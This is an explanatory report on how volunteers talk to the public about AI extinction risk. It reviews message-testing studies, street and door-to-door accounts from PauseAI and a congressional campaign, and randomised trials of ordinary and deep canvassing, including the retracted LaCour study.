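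Feeling close to a problem didn't reliably change what people wanted done about it. People who wrote about satellites became much more supportive of protective measures than people who wrote about something unrelated (d = 0.67). For science funding, the difference was only 0.10 and could have been zero. The researchers changed their policy questions between the two experiments, which may explain part of the gap. They also found bigger effects among people who knew less about the issue. Neither problem is anything like extinction, because people can't imagine their own lives the day after it.

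Both sides can cite real results on effectiveness because the studies measured different things. Trippenbach and colleagues showed that people prefer messages about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about existential risk make people take that risk a little more seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adds ratings from the audience of an extinction-first talk at Harvard. Settling the question would require randomly assigning people to hear about extinction first or jobs first, then comparing what they believed and did weeks later, and nobody seems to have run such a trial.

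Engagious recommends a compromise that starts with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in and then future catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations. People of both political leanings responded well to it. However, Engagious tested only this order, so its results can't show whether the script worked because it started with nearer harms.

Critics of the extinction argument have long had the opposite concern, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this and found no consistent sign of it. In the first experiment, people who had read existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, readers of such headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result,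 but the third experiment found no such drop. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this research to argue that one worry about AI usually strengthens another.

If that is right, volunteers shouldn't lose the sympathy of someone who cares about jobs by mentioning extinction. But a campaign that talks about jobs in order to reduce extinction risk needs concern to spread from the nearer harm to the distant one, and the experiments that looked for distraction weren't designed to show that. Talking about jobs also leaves less time to discuss extinction in a two-minute conversation, which a survey can't capture.

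With either opening, volunteers can also use advice from the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm. The *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024. The research was about AI's social effects and didn't cover extinction, but a volunteer who makes extinction sound certain gives people little reason to come to a meeting.

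### Honesty, and what recruits will support

Some of the disagreement would remain even if a trial showed that talking about jobs worked better. If someone who volunteered because of extinction risk talks only about jobs and then collects an email address, the visitor has joined a group without knowing its purpose and may feel tricked at the first meeting. Other people would call the volunteer's approach ordinary tact, because every conversation has to start somewhere and a volunteer who also worries about jobs isn't lying by saying so.

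PauseAI's leafleting guide advises accepting a visitor's worry and building on it, which can be honest or dishonest depending on how the conversation continues. It suggests telling people that they are "more right than they know", which at least promises an explanation of the larger danger. A reasonable rule would be to mention extinction before asking anyone to sign up. A group that exists mainly because it fears extinction would break that rule by using the playbook's booth script, which never mentions it.

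A volunteer who opens by saying that extinction is certain, or that all experts expect it, would mislead people just as much as one who leaves it out.

The hardest question is whether people recruited on nearer harms will support measures to prevent extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think they could be persuaded to, if campaigners keep connecting the two. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules and institutions could later help with catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how separate campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a lasting environmental agenda.

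Trippenbach and colleagues also describe how the campaign could fail. Politicians might respond to worried parents with age limits or parental controls, and the public would then lose interest before anything had changed for the most powerful systems. AI companies might dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues call the environmental comparison a heuristic and not a prediction, which seems right, since they offer no evidence that the same thing is happening with AI.

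Engagious found in its first round that people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone who comes to a meeting because of jobs may therefore back safety rules without accepting the extinction argument. Engagious now recommends a script that proposes government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for companies to use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement, which should interest a group that wants a treaty.

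None of those policies is a halt, though, and people's worries don't always match a group's demands. A safety test wouldn't protect an accountant from losing work to a perfectly safe AI. The accountant has a better reason to support PauseAI's halt, but might want it to continue after researchers had solved the control problem, when PauseAI's own argument for it would no longer apply. A parent who wants chatbots kept away from children may be satisfied with a law that does nothing to slow the race to build superintelligence.

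A group that recruits on nearer harms can check for this problem without a large study. A month after people sign up, it could ask them whether they would still want a halt if every worker who lost a job to AI kept their full salary. If most say no, the group has mainly recruited people who are worried about jobs.

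## What volunteers hear from strangers

The people in those message tests had agreed to take part, whereas street volunteers talk to whoever stops and hear answers that no pollster would think to list. Four people have described such conversations in some detail: a political canvasser in Manhattan, someone who ran a survey at front doors and in parks, a traveller who interviewed people between Chicago and California, and an organiser at PauseAI. All four take the dangers of AI seriously, which probably affected what they noticed.

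### Four accounts

In spring 2026 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. One of his street canvassers had canvassed for about 160 hours on various campaigns since 2020, including about five recent shifts for Bores. The canvasser reported four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. About 90% of voters stayed for the whole talk about AI, which the canvasser had never seen with any other issue.

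A conversation counted as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode, and the canvasser judged that the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. An observer could check the first condition, but the second is the canvasser's guess. *Gears for political races*, by another Bores volunteer, says that shifts lasted two to four hours, so five of them would have produced between 40 and 160 such conversations. It estimates that the average canvasser had about three meaningful conversations an hour, and reports that canvassers claimed to persuade about one person an hour. The experienced canvasser may have been better than most, or may have used a looser definition of persuasion.

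Voters in this district had also heard more about AI than most Americans. According to *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, a political fund opposed to AI regulation had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against Bores by April, and AI had arguably become his main issue. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that he lost to Micah Lasher in June, after groups linked to AI companies had spent millions on each side. A few hundred good conversations could easily have no visible effect on the result of a congressional race, so his defeat doesn't show that they failed.

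A first-time canvasser for Bores had a different experience, writing in a comment on the April update that most people who stopped for long had a grievance about some other part of New York politics. Another volunteer replied that perhaps 90% of people wanted to discuss AI in depth, and attributed this to skill or luck in steering the conversation. This was probably the same experienced canvasser, since the figure matches, so the reply can't count as independent support. The canvasser said that other volunteers who cared about AI safety got similar results, but none of them explicitly used the language of existential risk.

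The survey volunteer, with help from two friends, questioned 101 people in New York and New Jersey. About half answered at their front doors and half outdoors, mostly in parks. About ten answered in Spanish because they spoke no English. Ninety-six gave an opinion on whether anyone should develop superhuman AI. Only two of them wanted it developed under current rules or as fast as possible. Almost everyone worried that it could become too powerful for humans to control.

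If the 96 had been a random sample, the true share who wanted to press ahead could have been as high as 7%, which is still a small minority. A more serious problem is how the volunteer obtained the answers. Reading out every option confused people, so the volunteer let them talk and then offered the two or three options that seemed closest. When someone rambled and wouldn't choose, the volunteer usually chose for them. The survey also left out apartment buildings, where a large share of New Yorkers live, although the interviews in parks may have reached some of their residents.

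When the volunteer asked whether people would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported "limits on developing more powerful AI", some who had just said they hated AI answered "much less likely", apparently because they remembered only the last few words of the question. A volunteer at a table who talks about "limits on frontier development" could be misunderstood in the same way without finding out. A few respondents had never heard of AI, and self-driving cars were often the example that helped them most.

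A traveller went from Chicago to Berkeley by bicycle and train in 2026, interviewing people along the way and posting clips online, but did not say how many people were interviewed. Hardly any of them outside the technology industry seemed to follow AI closely. The traveller took the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900 people, as a guide to how much the best-informed Iowans know. That inference is weak, because Iowa has two large research universities.

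Most people in these interviews became worried once they thought about the next ten years, but the traveller had often led them there. The traveller would first get them to accept that AI would surpass human intelligence within 10 or 20 years, then ask what would happen next. Once they had accepted that, most people could hardly say anything except that it sounded scary.

People also complained about how much water AI uses, but most dropped the subject when the traveller told them it wasn't a huge concern. The traveller concluded that these complaints came from a deeper fear of change. Another explanation may be that people tend to agree with a confident stranger, in which case their agreement about superhuman AI is little better evidence of what they believe than their agreement about water.

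The PauseAI organiser, who runs welcome meetings for new members, estimated that between a quarter and a half of people are open to the idea of extinction risk or have already heard of it. Most of the others don't argue, but they pay more attention when the volunteer talks about unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. The organiser relied on personal experience and other volunteers' reports, and gave no counts. The estimate also doesn't separate people who find the idea plausible from people who have heard it and think it's silly.

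According to the organiser, volunteers initially meet the most suspicion from people who think they are promoting AI. Another organiser told a similar story at a PauseAI US conference in 2026. People saw "AI" on the banner above a petition table, came over and asked whether the group was for or against it. Many signed as soon as they heard "against", but the group can't learn from such a quick signature what about AI the person opposes.

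### Jobs and the fear of not being needed

People tend to bring up jobs before extinction. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, seven in ten Americans said they expected AI to cut jobs. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone. Job loss was among their most common worries, along with weak regulation and misinformation. Respondents talked about their own work and households, and one 79-year-old woman pointed out that robots don't buy consumer goods.

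The Bores canvasser suggested that PauseAI's advice to build on a worry like this might work because people half-consciously treat a recession and the apocalypse as the same kind of thing. On this theory, someone already talking about mass unemployment will also talk about safety testing. The canvasser offered no evidence for this and admitted that safety testing does not directly affect unemployment.

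A better answer is that companies are trying to build systems that can do any job a person can, and that such systems would be hard to stop if they went wrong. This shows the visitor how the two worries are connected. The volunteer still has to explain why the systems might go wrong, because they could take every job while doing exactly what their owners wanted.

Most people the traveller spoke to strongly disliked the idea of a world where machines did all the work, the state looked after everyone and nobody needed them. When the traveller asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone soon, they tended to say, without much emotion, that it sounded possible. Perhaps people can picture a life without purpose more easily than the end of the world. A volunteer could start a lively conversation by asking about a world where nobody needs them, but should not mistake the reaction for concern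 about extinction.

Some volunteers used to expect that other worries about AI would lead to worry about extinction risk in time. One person who spent about a year at PauseAI's international organisation had thought that people who joined for any reason would come round to extinction risk, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come round to the moral case. That person now thinks the strategy is a bad idea.

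### "Like in the films"

Voters ask volunteers about Skynet, the military computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. In Engagious's second round of focus groups, participants also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, though the script they heard had already mentioned Hollywood.

In the online discussion of the Bores canvasser's account, someone suggested the quick reply that Skynet was science fiction because nobody hands nuclear weapons to a program they don't understand, and "now we're doing that". The commenter meant only that people are taking foolish risks with a technology they don't understand, but a stranger would reasonably hear a claim that AI controls nuclear weapons. The volunteer would then have to prove it or take it back. A safer reply is that companies release systems they don't fully understand and let them act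 on real computers, with the Hugging Face break-in as the example.

Films can also make people wary of AI. One woman in Slingshot's survey opposed using AI in war because in Hollywood's versions "it never ends well". A volunteer should still tell her that the argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on robots that hate people. If she thinks PauseAI expects the plot of *Terminator*, the first sceptic she talks to will find it easy to change her mind.

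A few people in the door-and-park survey wouldn't discuss superhuman AI because they thought it was impossible. The survey volunteer suspected that many of the people who were excited about AI thought so too, since they often became worried when asked to suppose that it could exist. Asking this is a good way to keep the conversation going, but someone who becomes worried may still think superhuman AI is unlikely, since the volunteer hasn't yet given them any reason to believe otherwise.

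### "Nothing can be done"

The PauseAI organiser said the strongest resistance comes from people who think social change is impossible, rather than from people who like AI. In Slingshot's survey, some people also thought the process had already gone too far to stop, though more expressed fear than resignation.

In an extreme case, one man told the survey volunteer that asking whether anyone should develop AI was like asking whether he wanted grass to be pink. He said rogue groups would build it even if 99% of people wanted no more AI. The volunteer answered that a ban would slow development a great deal because AI takes so much money and so many developers to build, but the man called that irrelevant.

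The volunteer's answer was good but incomplete. Training the most powerful systems takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so a small rogue group could not easily carry on alone. But the need for chips may not stop such a group permanently, because the same capability usually gets cheaper to build over time. The answer also doesn't address the concern of someone who thinks governments will never agree to a ban. A volunteer can tell that person about treaties that seemed unlikely until countries signed them, or can move on, because someone who rejects the question itself is unlikely to come to a meeting.

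### Politicians and other countries

Some people in the survey worried about AI but opposed any politician who promised to limit it, because they didn't trust politicians. Liberals in Engagious's focus groups feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Naming a specific measure is a fair answer to someone who expects a vague new bureaucracy, but it doesn't answer the woman's question. She would need to hear who checks the companies, who checks the inspectors and what happens to a company that lies. A volunteer who doesn't know should say so, since a made-up answer would confirm her suspicions.

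Strangers may distrust the messenger too. *Gears for political races* describes a woman in Manhattan who was unlikely to support Bores because he had worked at the data company Palantir and because the AI company Anthropic was supporting his campaign. A canvasser spent about ten minutes discussing both points with her. Some people who answered their doors wanted to know a lot about the survey volunteer before they would answer any questions. PauseAI volunteers should expect strangers to ask who pays them.

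Strangers also raise concerns about other countries. A few people in the survey opposed treaties because they thought other governments would cheat. PauseAI US trains its volunteers to answer worries about China by saying that they want a treaty that binds both China and the United States. Its talking points also include the claims that China has said it doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements during the Cold War, and that inspectors could check compliance by tracking chips.

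Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, said he gave this answer to a congressional staff member who asked whether he was one of "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy agreed that pausing alone would be foolish for the United States, and said that the two countries should negotiate as they would have in the Cold War. The staff member reportedly said "huh". That's a modest result, but Leahy had moved the conversation from an insult to whether a deal could work.

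This is a good reply to anyone who thinks PauseAI wants America to disarm on its own, but a weaker one to anyone worried about cheating. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, so both sides can cite Cold War examples. Chips may be easier to track than germs, but that depends on inspections that governments haven't yet agreed to.

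Volunteers seem to hear little about AI's benefits. The traveller hardly ever met anyone who wanted to accept the danger in return for a longer life. When Engagious played its focus groups an optimistic script, people didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy. Enthusiasts may walk past a sign that warns about AI.

### What voters mean by "losing control"

The Bores canvasser told voters that people "could lose control over" AI, and that the companies building it were in an arms race and didn't know how it worked. The canvasser had expected voters to call AI a word predictor or a financial bubble, and was surprised that they accepted these claims. The canvasser concluded that voters had become open to talking about existential risk.

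One commenter disagreed, arguing that most hostility to AI is about how companies, governments and employers use it. Ordinary voters have no control over any of them, so "loss of control" sounds like something that is already happening. The commenter added that the idea of AI itself taking over is so strange that most people would think of it only when talking about a film.

The commenter compared the canvasser to UFO enthusiasts who hear that astronomers are worried about "the UFO problem" and assume that astronomers believe in alien spacecraft. The astronomers are actually worried that people keep believing in such spacecraft.

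The canvasser replied that nobody had asked voters to say they feared extinction more than unemployment. The aim was to share some alarm and then describe a candidate who wanted companies to be held responsible for mass damage, which matters more for catastrophic risk than banning medical advice from chatbots. The canvasser compared political allies to UFO enthusiasts and astronomers who discover that they both want better telescopes and don't have to agree about aliens.

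Other evidence gives each of them some support. A few of the 1,087 people in Slingshot's survey said, unprompted, that even AI's builders don't seem to be in control, which is close to what the canvasser meant. Many more complained about a lack of regulation. Another participant in the online discussion said that ordinary people mainly ask whether AI will take their job and whether it will take over the world, and that they take the job question more seriously. If that's typical, people know the idea of an AI takeover but may not think of it when a canvasser mentions control.

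The door-and-park survey asked about control more clearly. It described superhuman AI as "far smarter than any human at nearly everything" and asked about it becoming too powerful for humans to control, which would be hard to mistake for a question about greedy employers. Nearly everyone was worried. This suggests that people can understand what a canvasser means when someone spells it out, although they were responding to an idea the volunteer had just given them.

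The canvasser's defence works best for an election, because a vote for Bores counted the same whether the voter feared runaway AI or greedy companies. The defence works less well for PauseAI, which wants a halt. The canvasser conceded that a serious movement to stop AI would split the alliance, because a full stop would now cause a recession that would hurt people worried about their jobs.

When a voter worries about losing control of AI, a volunteer can find out what they mean by asking, "Lose control to whom?" Someone who answers "the billionaires" is worried about misuse, and the volunteer can then choose whether to explain the danger of AI itself escaping human control. A volunteer who doesn't ask could mistake concerns about misuse for fear of extinction.

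### People will talk, but did they change?

In all four accounts, strangers talked with volunteers about AI, often for longer than the volunteers expected. This is the most reliable finding in the accounts because volunteers can directly observe how long a person stays, even if the person is only being polite.

The accounts don't show what share of the public would do the same. PauseAI tells volunteers to offer leaflets only to people who aren't absorbed in a phone or a conversation. The survey volunteer advises beginners to walk up to whoever in the park looks open to a chat. Volunteers therefore hear mostly from friendly people. The Bores canvasser's 90% probably also leaves out everyone who walked straight past.

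Politeness makes it hard to interpret what people say. PauseAI tells beginners that nearly everyone is extremely polite in most places, and that many people who stop will assume the volunteer knows the subject. This is good news for a nervous beginner, but a visitor may nod at a claim because arguing seems rude or because they think the volunteer is an expert.

The wording of a question can change the answer even when people aren't answering out of politeness. People in Slingshot's survey leaned against using AI in war when asked about it in general, but when a question described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more supported it than opposed it. A volunteer who asks whether AI should make decisions about life and death will hear different answers from one who asks whether it should help doctors read scans, and either could report the result as what people think about AI.

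*Gears for political races* describes several conversations and gives a canvasser's estimate of how likely each voter was to support Bores before and after. For a Frenchman at a farmers' market who thought Bores's AI law was too burdensome, the estimate rose from 5% to 30%. He had taken a leaflet that he refused at first and made approving noises about an endorsement on the back. Those are real signs of interest, but the percentages are the canvasser's guesses, and nobody checked them later. The paper heavily discounts canvassers' claims because voters may be polite and volunteers may be too hopeful.

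The Bores canvasser also thought voters had become more open to the subject within about six months, although Pew's national figures for concern about AI had barely moved since 2023. Concern could have risen in Manhattan, where the campaign had put AI in the news, or people could have become more willing to discuss a worry they already had. The canvasser might also have been wrong about what voters would have said in 2025.

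None of the four accounts includes a comparison group, and none reports asking the same people again a week later. The people who dropped their objection about water after one sentence from the traveller may have returned to it soon afterwards, and any views they expressed about superhuman AI may not have lasted either.

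## Deep canvassing: how it is done and what trials found

None of those volunteers had a comparison group, but political scientists have for years run canvassing trials that include one. Many of these trials tested ordinary campaign visits, in which a canvasser delivers a message and leaves. Their results are the baseline for judging deep canvassing.

### What an ordinary visit achieves

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that campaign contact has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. In the earlier experiments, which covered mail, phone calls and advertising as well as visits, contact in the last two months of a campaign persuaded about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading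 of the data.

Visits and phone calls in those two months did little better, gaining a candidate 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66) with the new experiments included. Weak canvassers probably don't explain the small effect, since all nine new experiments used Working America, a national canvassing organisation whose visits raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points, more than such visits usually do. Its canvassers also followed a sensible script, in which they asked which issue felt most urgent to the voter's family and which candidate the voter preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue.

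The exceptions Kalla and Broockman found mostly fit their view that party labels and competing arguments leave campaigns little room to persuade. In Ohio in 2016, visits around the start of September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate (d = 0.12), but the effect on the same voters had disappeared by election day. In a Philadelphia mayoral primary, where every candidate was a Democrat, a visit raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. Campaigns on ballot measures, which appear without party labels, gained an average of 3.2 points, though much of that evidence comes from mail.

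Careful targeting may also help. In the last months of the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to find out which voters its visits persuaded, then concentrated on similar people. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have, according to a summary by Kalla and Broockman (2017). That figure doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and the researchers warn in the full paper that the success could be a fluke. Few volunteer groups could afford to run such experiments.

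Pons (2018), *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, found a more hopeful result in France. It studied door-to-door visits for François Hollande, the Socialist candidate in the 2012 presidential election. About 80,000 volunteers knocked on five million doors, and Pons told the American Economic Association that their conversations usually lasted three to five minutes. The precincts they were supposed to visit were chosen at random, so Pons could compare official vote counts instead of relying on survey answers, which people might give out of politeness.

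The visits had no effect on turnout but raised Hollande's share of the vote by 3.24 points in the first round and 2.75 in the second, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*. These figures come from the 791 of 3,260 territories where canvassers followed the random list. Pons found no significant effect across all the territories, as expected when canvassers who ignore the list blur the difference between the two groups. But the territories that followed the list may also have had better organisers.

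J-PAL describes the effect as largely persistent, but its figures for later elections are much smaller. The Socialists gained 0.94 points in the first round of the parliamentary elections a month later and 0.37 points in the 2014 European elections, when they did badly everywhere. Door-to-door canvassing was rare in France, and Pons recalls that people were very surprised to see a canvasser. A short visit can apparently change votes when canvassing is unusual and the voter is undecided.

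### A deep canvassing conversation, step by step

A deep canvasser also knocks unannounced, but spends most of the visit asking questions and listening. The steps below follow the script that canvassers in Tennessee and California used in 2018 to talk about unauthorised immigrants. Kalla and Broockman describe the script in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020).

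The canvasser first asks where the voter stands on a policy, and many groups ask for a number. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, staff of the US congresswoman Ayanna Pressley who canvassed her district about cancelling student debt asked people to rate their support from one to ten. The canvasser then asks why, and what considerations the voter sees on each side. A voter who says "six" usually gives a reason for not saying "ten", which tells the canvasser what to ask about.

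The next step is to listen without judging the answer. This can be hard, because the voter may say something hostile about the canvasser or people the canvasser loves. Canvassers were trained to make clear that "we're not there to judge them and we're curious about their honest experience". They didn't have to agree, but they were not to argue or express disapproval.

Then the canvasser and the voter exchange stories. Canvassers asked whether voters knew any immigrants and talked about immigrants they knew, or about their own lives if they were immigrants. Most importantly, they asked voters to describe "a time when someone showed [them] compassion when [they] really needed it". The organisers spent about six weeks trying out questions on people outside the trial. They also tried asking about a time when the voter showed compassion to somebody else, but canvassers felt this did less to help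 voters understand what immigrants go through.

The canvasser's story should be personal and relevant. Amy Cooper, a volunteer in North Carolina, canvassed to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. She told voters that she'd had a dangerous condition in pregnancy and would have died if she hadn't qualified for Medicaid.

After the stories, the canvasser helps the voter connect them to the policy. In an invented example, a man says immigrants should have followed the rules. When the canvasser asks about compassion, the man remembers a foreman who kept his job open for him when he was in hospital. The canvasser tells him about a friend whose parents brought her to the country when she was four and who now fears deportation, then asks whether the two stories have anything in common. He might then supply the argument himself, by saying that everyone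 needs a break at some point.

The canvasser waits until this point to correct common misconceptions and explain why they support the policy. Finally, the canvasser asks for the rating again, or asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind and why. Saying a change aloud is meant to help people remember it, but Kalla and Broockman didn't test this step separately.

A higher rating at the end is poor evidence that the conversation worked. In an interview quoted by Common Dreams, Pressley's organising director said that people moved up the scale by an average of two points. People gave both ratings to the canvasser, so some of that rise is probably a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think is wanted. The second rating helps keep the conversation focused, but a trial needs a later survey that seems unrelated to the visit.

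In the 2018 trial, conversations with people who came to the door averaged 11 minutes. About 70% of these people finished the whole conversation, and 77% told a personal story.

Kalla and Broockman say deep canvassing works because it is less likely to make people defend their self-image. Changing your mind in front of a stranger means admitting you were wrong and perhaps that someone has manipulated you. People can also rebut a fact more easily than a personal experience. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can answer that they still compete for jobs, but a friend's fear of deportation is hard to dispute. Dave Fleischer, who led the team that developed deep canvassing, gave a simpler explanation, telling The Assembly that voters later "remembered we were nice, and they remembered what they told us."

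### The first famous result was fabricated

Fleischer's team at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008 by passing Proposition 8. In December 2014 the journal *Science* published a study that appeared to show it worked very well. Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, reported that a single conversation of about 20 minutes had increased support for same-sex marriage, and that the change was still there nine months later if the canvasser was gay. Other campaigns copied the method and funders moved money towards it.

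David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, discovered the problem while preparing a similar trial in Miami. Far fewer people answered their survey invitations than LaCour said had answered his. They contacted the survey company he had named, which told them it knew nothing about the project. They also found that the answers he said he had collected before the canvassing closely matched data from an existing national survey. With Peter Aronow of Yale University, they published their concerns in May 2015.

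Green, who had not known about the deception, quickly asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did. LaCour denied misconduct, according to WGBH's *Study Finds Deep Conversations Can Reduce Transgender Prejudice* (2016). Fleischer, whose volunteers had held the real conversations, called every reporter who had covered the study to say that the team no longer had evidence.

Nobody had measured the effects of deep canvassing, so the fraud wasn't evidence that it failed. But the false result is easy to find in older articles and training materials. A claim that one 20-minute talk changed minds for nine months may come from LaCour and Green, so its source is worth checking.

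### The Miami trial

Broockman and Kalla went ahead with their own trial. In December 2014 Miami-Dade County had passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and local campaigners feared a backlash. The Los Angeles team joined SAVE, an LGBT organisation in South Florida, to canvass voters about the law in 2015.

For *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) first wrote to 68,378 registered voters and invited them to take a series of online surveys on many subjects. The 1,825 who answered had no reason to connect the surveys with a canvasser's later visit. The researchers then randomly assigned 913 of them to a conversation about transgender people and 912 to a placebo conversation about recycling, with everyone in the same household getting the same subject.

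Fifty-six canvassers, 15 of them transgender, went to the homes, and 501 people on the list came to the door. In the real conversations, canvassers told voters that they might one day have to vote on the law, asked for their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked voters about a time when somebody had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to compare it with what transgender people experience. The researchers surveyed the 501 people again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, and 385 replied to the last survey.

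People who'd had the real conversation were more accepting of transgender people in all four surveys. The conversation raised their ratings by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Attitudes changed among both registered Democrats and registered Republicans. Both transgender and other canvassers succeeded, which contradicted LaCour and Green's claim about which canvassers could do so.

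The results on the law itself are less convincing. In the first two surveys, the conversation did not change support for it. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", which canvassers had explained to the others. They registered this suspicion in advance and added a definition to the six-week survey. People who had the real conversation were then 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3.

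The researchers next showed everyone a hostile television advertisement from another campaign. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the gap between them stayed at about 0.40 points. By three months the advertisement's effect had worn off, but a gap of 0.30 points remained. These two gaps are statistically significant in a test that looks only for a change in the direction the researchers expected, but narrowly miss significance in the stricter test that allows for a change in either direction.

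Fewer than 3% of the voters who got a letter took the first survey, and people who answer such letters may also be more willing to listen to a canvasser. Random assignment can't show how the rest would have reacted. Broockman and Kalla released all their data so that others could check the work, which mattered more than usual after LaCour.

### Beginners get smaller effects

The Miami canvassers had help from the people who invented the method. Kalla and Broockman's 2020 paper reports three randomised trials with seven other organisations, none of which had experience of this sort of canvassing. In these trials, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States.

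In the table, "opened the door" includes people who refused to talk once they heard the subject. For the phone trial, it means people who answered the call. "Started talking" includes only people who gave a first opinion on the policy.

| Trial | Average length | d, everyone who opened the door | d, people who started talking | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | 10 minutes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
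| Immigration, stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3 to 6 months |
| Immigration, arguments alone | 5 minutes | 0.02 (may be zero) | 0.03 (may be zero) | 3 to 6 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video | 10.5 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

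The immigration trial is the most useful of these because it tested whether stories add anything. It ran in Tennessee and two California counties between August and October 2018, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border. People were randomly assigned to one of three conversations. Some had the full conversation described above. Others had the same conversation without the stories; canvassers still asked for an opinion, corrected misconceptions and gave their reasons. The rest had a one-minute placebo chat about something else.

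The full conversation made people more supportive of policies that help unauthorised immigrants. The effect was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 in the final survey, an average of about four and a half months after the visit. Prejudice fell by slightly less, and by the final survey the reduction was no longer clearly different from zero. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on policy support or prejudice. The difference between the two versions was itself statistically significant, which is stronger evidence of a difference than finding a significant effect for only one of them.

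The conversations without stories were also less than half as long, so the extra six minutes of attention might have helped whatever the two people talked about. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in the trial that used a video. They add that filling the time with more arguments would have created a different problem, because nobody could tell whether those particular arguments were bad. Both points are reasonable, but this trial still compares 11 minutes of stories and arguments with five minutes of arguments, so it doesn't show whether 11 minutes of patient argument would work on a doorstep.

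Most voters had also heard the arguments about immigration many times before. In France, short political discussions seem to have won votes even though the canvassers' instructions didn't include exchanging personal stories. Arguments may have more effect on people who haven't already heard them or chosen a side.

Conversations can also make people care more about an issue while moving their opinions away from the canvasser's position. *Pounding the Pavement* (Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Broome County, New York, after the 2016 election. Canvassers gave voters a gentle argument for or against regulating campaign finance, or talked about fracking as a placebo. The argument against reform may have strengthened people's support for reform. Hearing an argument they disagreed with also made people treat campaign finance as more important, both in the first two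 weeks and four to seven months later. A campaigner who wants people to care more about an issue might welcome that second result, but not if it happened because the conversation annoyed them.

### Why "one in ten" and 0.08 sound so different

Berkeley's press release about the Miami study, *LA LGBT Center's canvassing conversations reduce transphobia, study finds* (2016), said the conversations had changed the attitudes of about one in ten voters. A volunteer who also read about an effect of 0.08, which sounds like almost nothing, could easily think the researchers had contradicted themselves.

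The two figures come from different trials, and the effect in Miami was about twice as large. They are also calculated from different groups of people. The 0.08 includes everyone who opened the door, even those who refused to talk. Among people in Miami who started talking, d was 0.22.

Most of the remaining difference is a matter of units. Suppose attitudes follow a bell curve and half of the comparison group falls on the favourable side of a line drawn through the middle. A conversation with an effect of 0.22 moves everyone slightly to the right, which carries about 9 more people in 100 over the line. That is close to one in ten. For small effects there is a handy shortcut:

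extra people over the line, per 100 ≈ 40 × d

With a d of 0.08, about 3 more people in 100 cross the threshold. With a d of 0.12, the figure for people who started talking about immigration, about 5 more do. The press release doesn't show the calculation behind its one-in-ten figure, which may have been different from this one, but the numbers are at least compatible.

The word "changed" is a bigger problem because it suggests that one voter in ten dropped a prejudice and the other nine didn't. A trial that compares averages can't show this. The 10-point rise on the feeling thermometer could mean that everybody warmed by 10 points, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved. It is far more likely that people's ratings changed by different amounts and that some fell.

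The immigration trial found a small effect. Averaged across several policies, the share of people in strong support was 29% after the placebo and 33% after the full conversation. The share who supported the policies at all was only 2.2 points higher, a difference that chance could just barely explain. So some of the change came from people who already agreed and became firmer.

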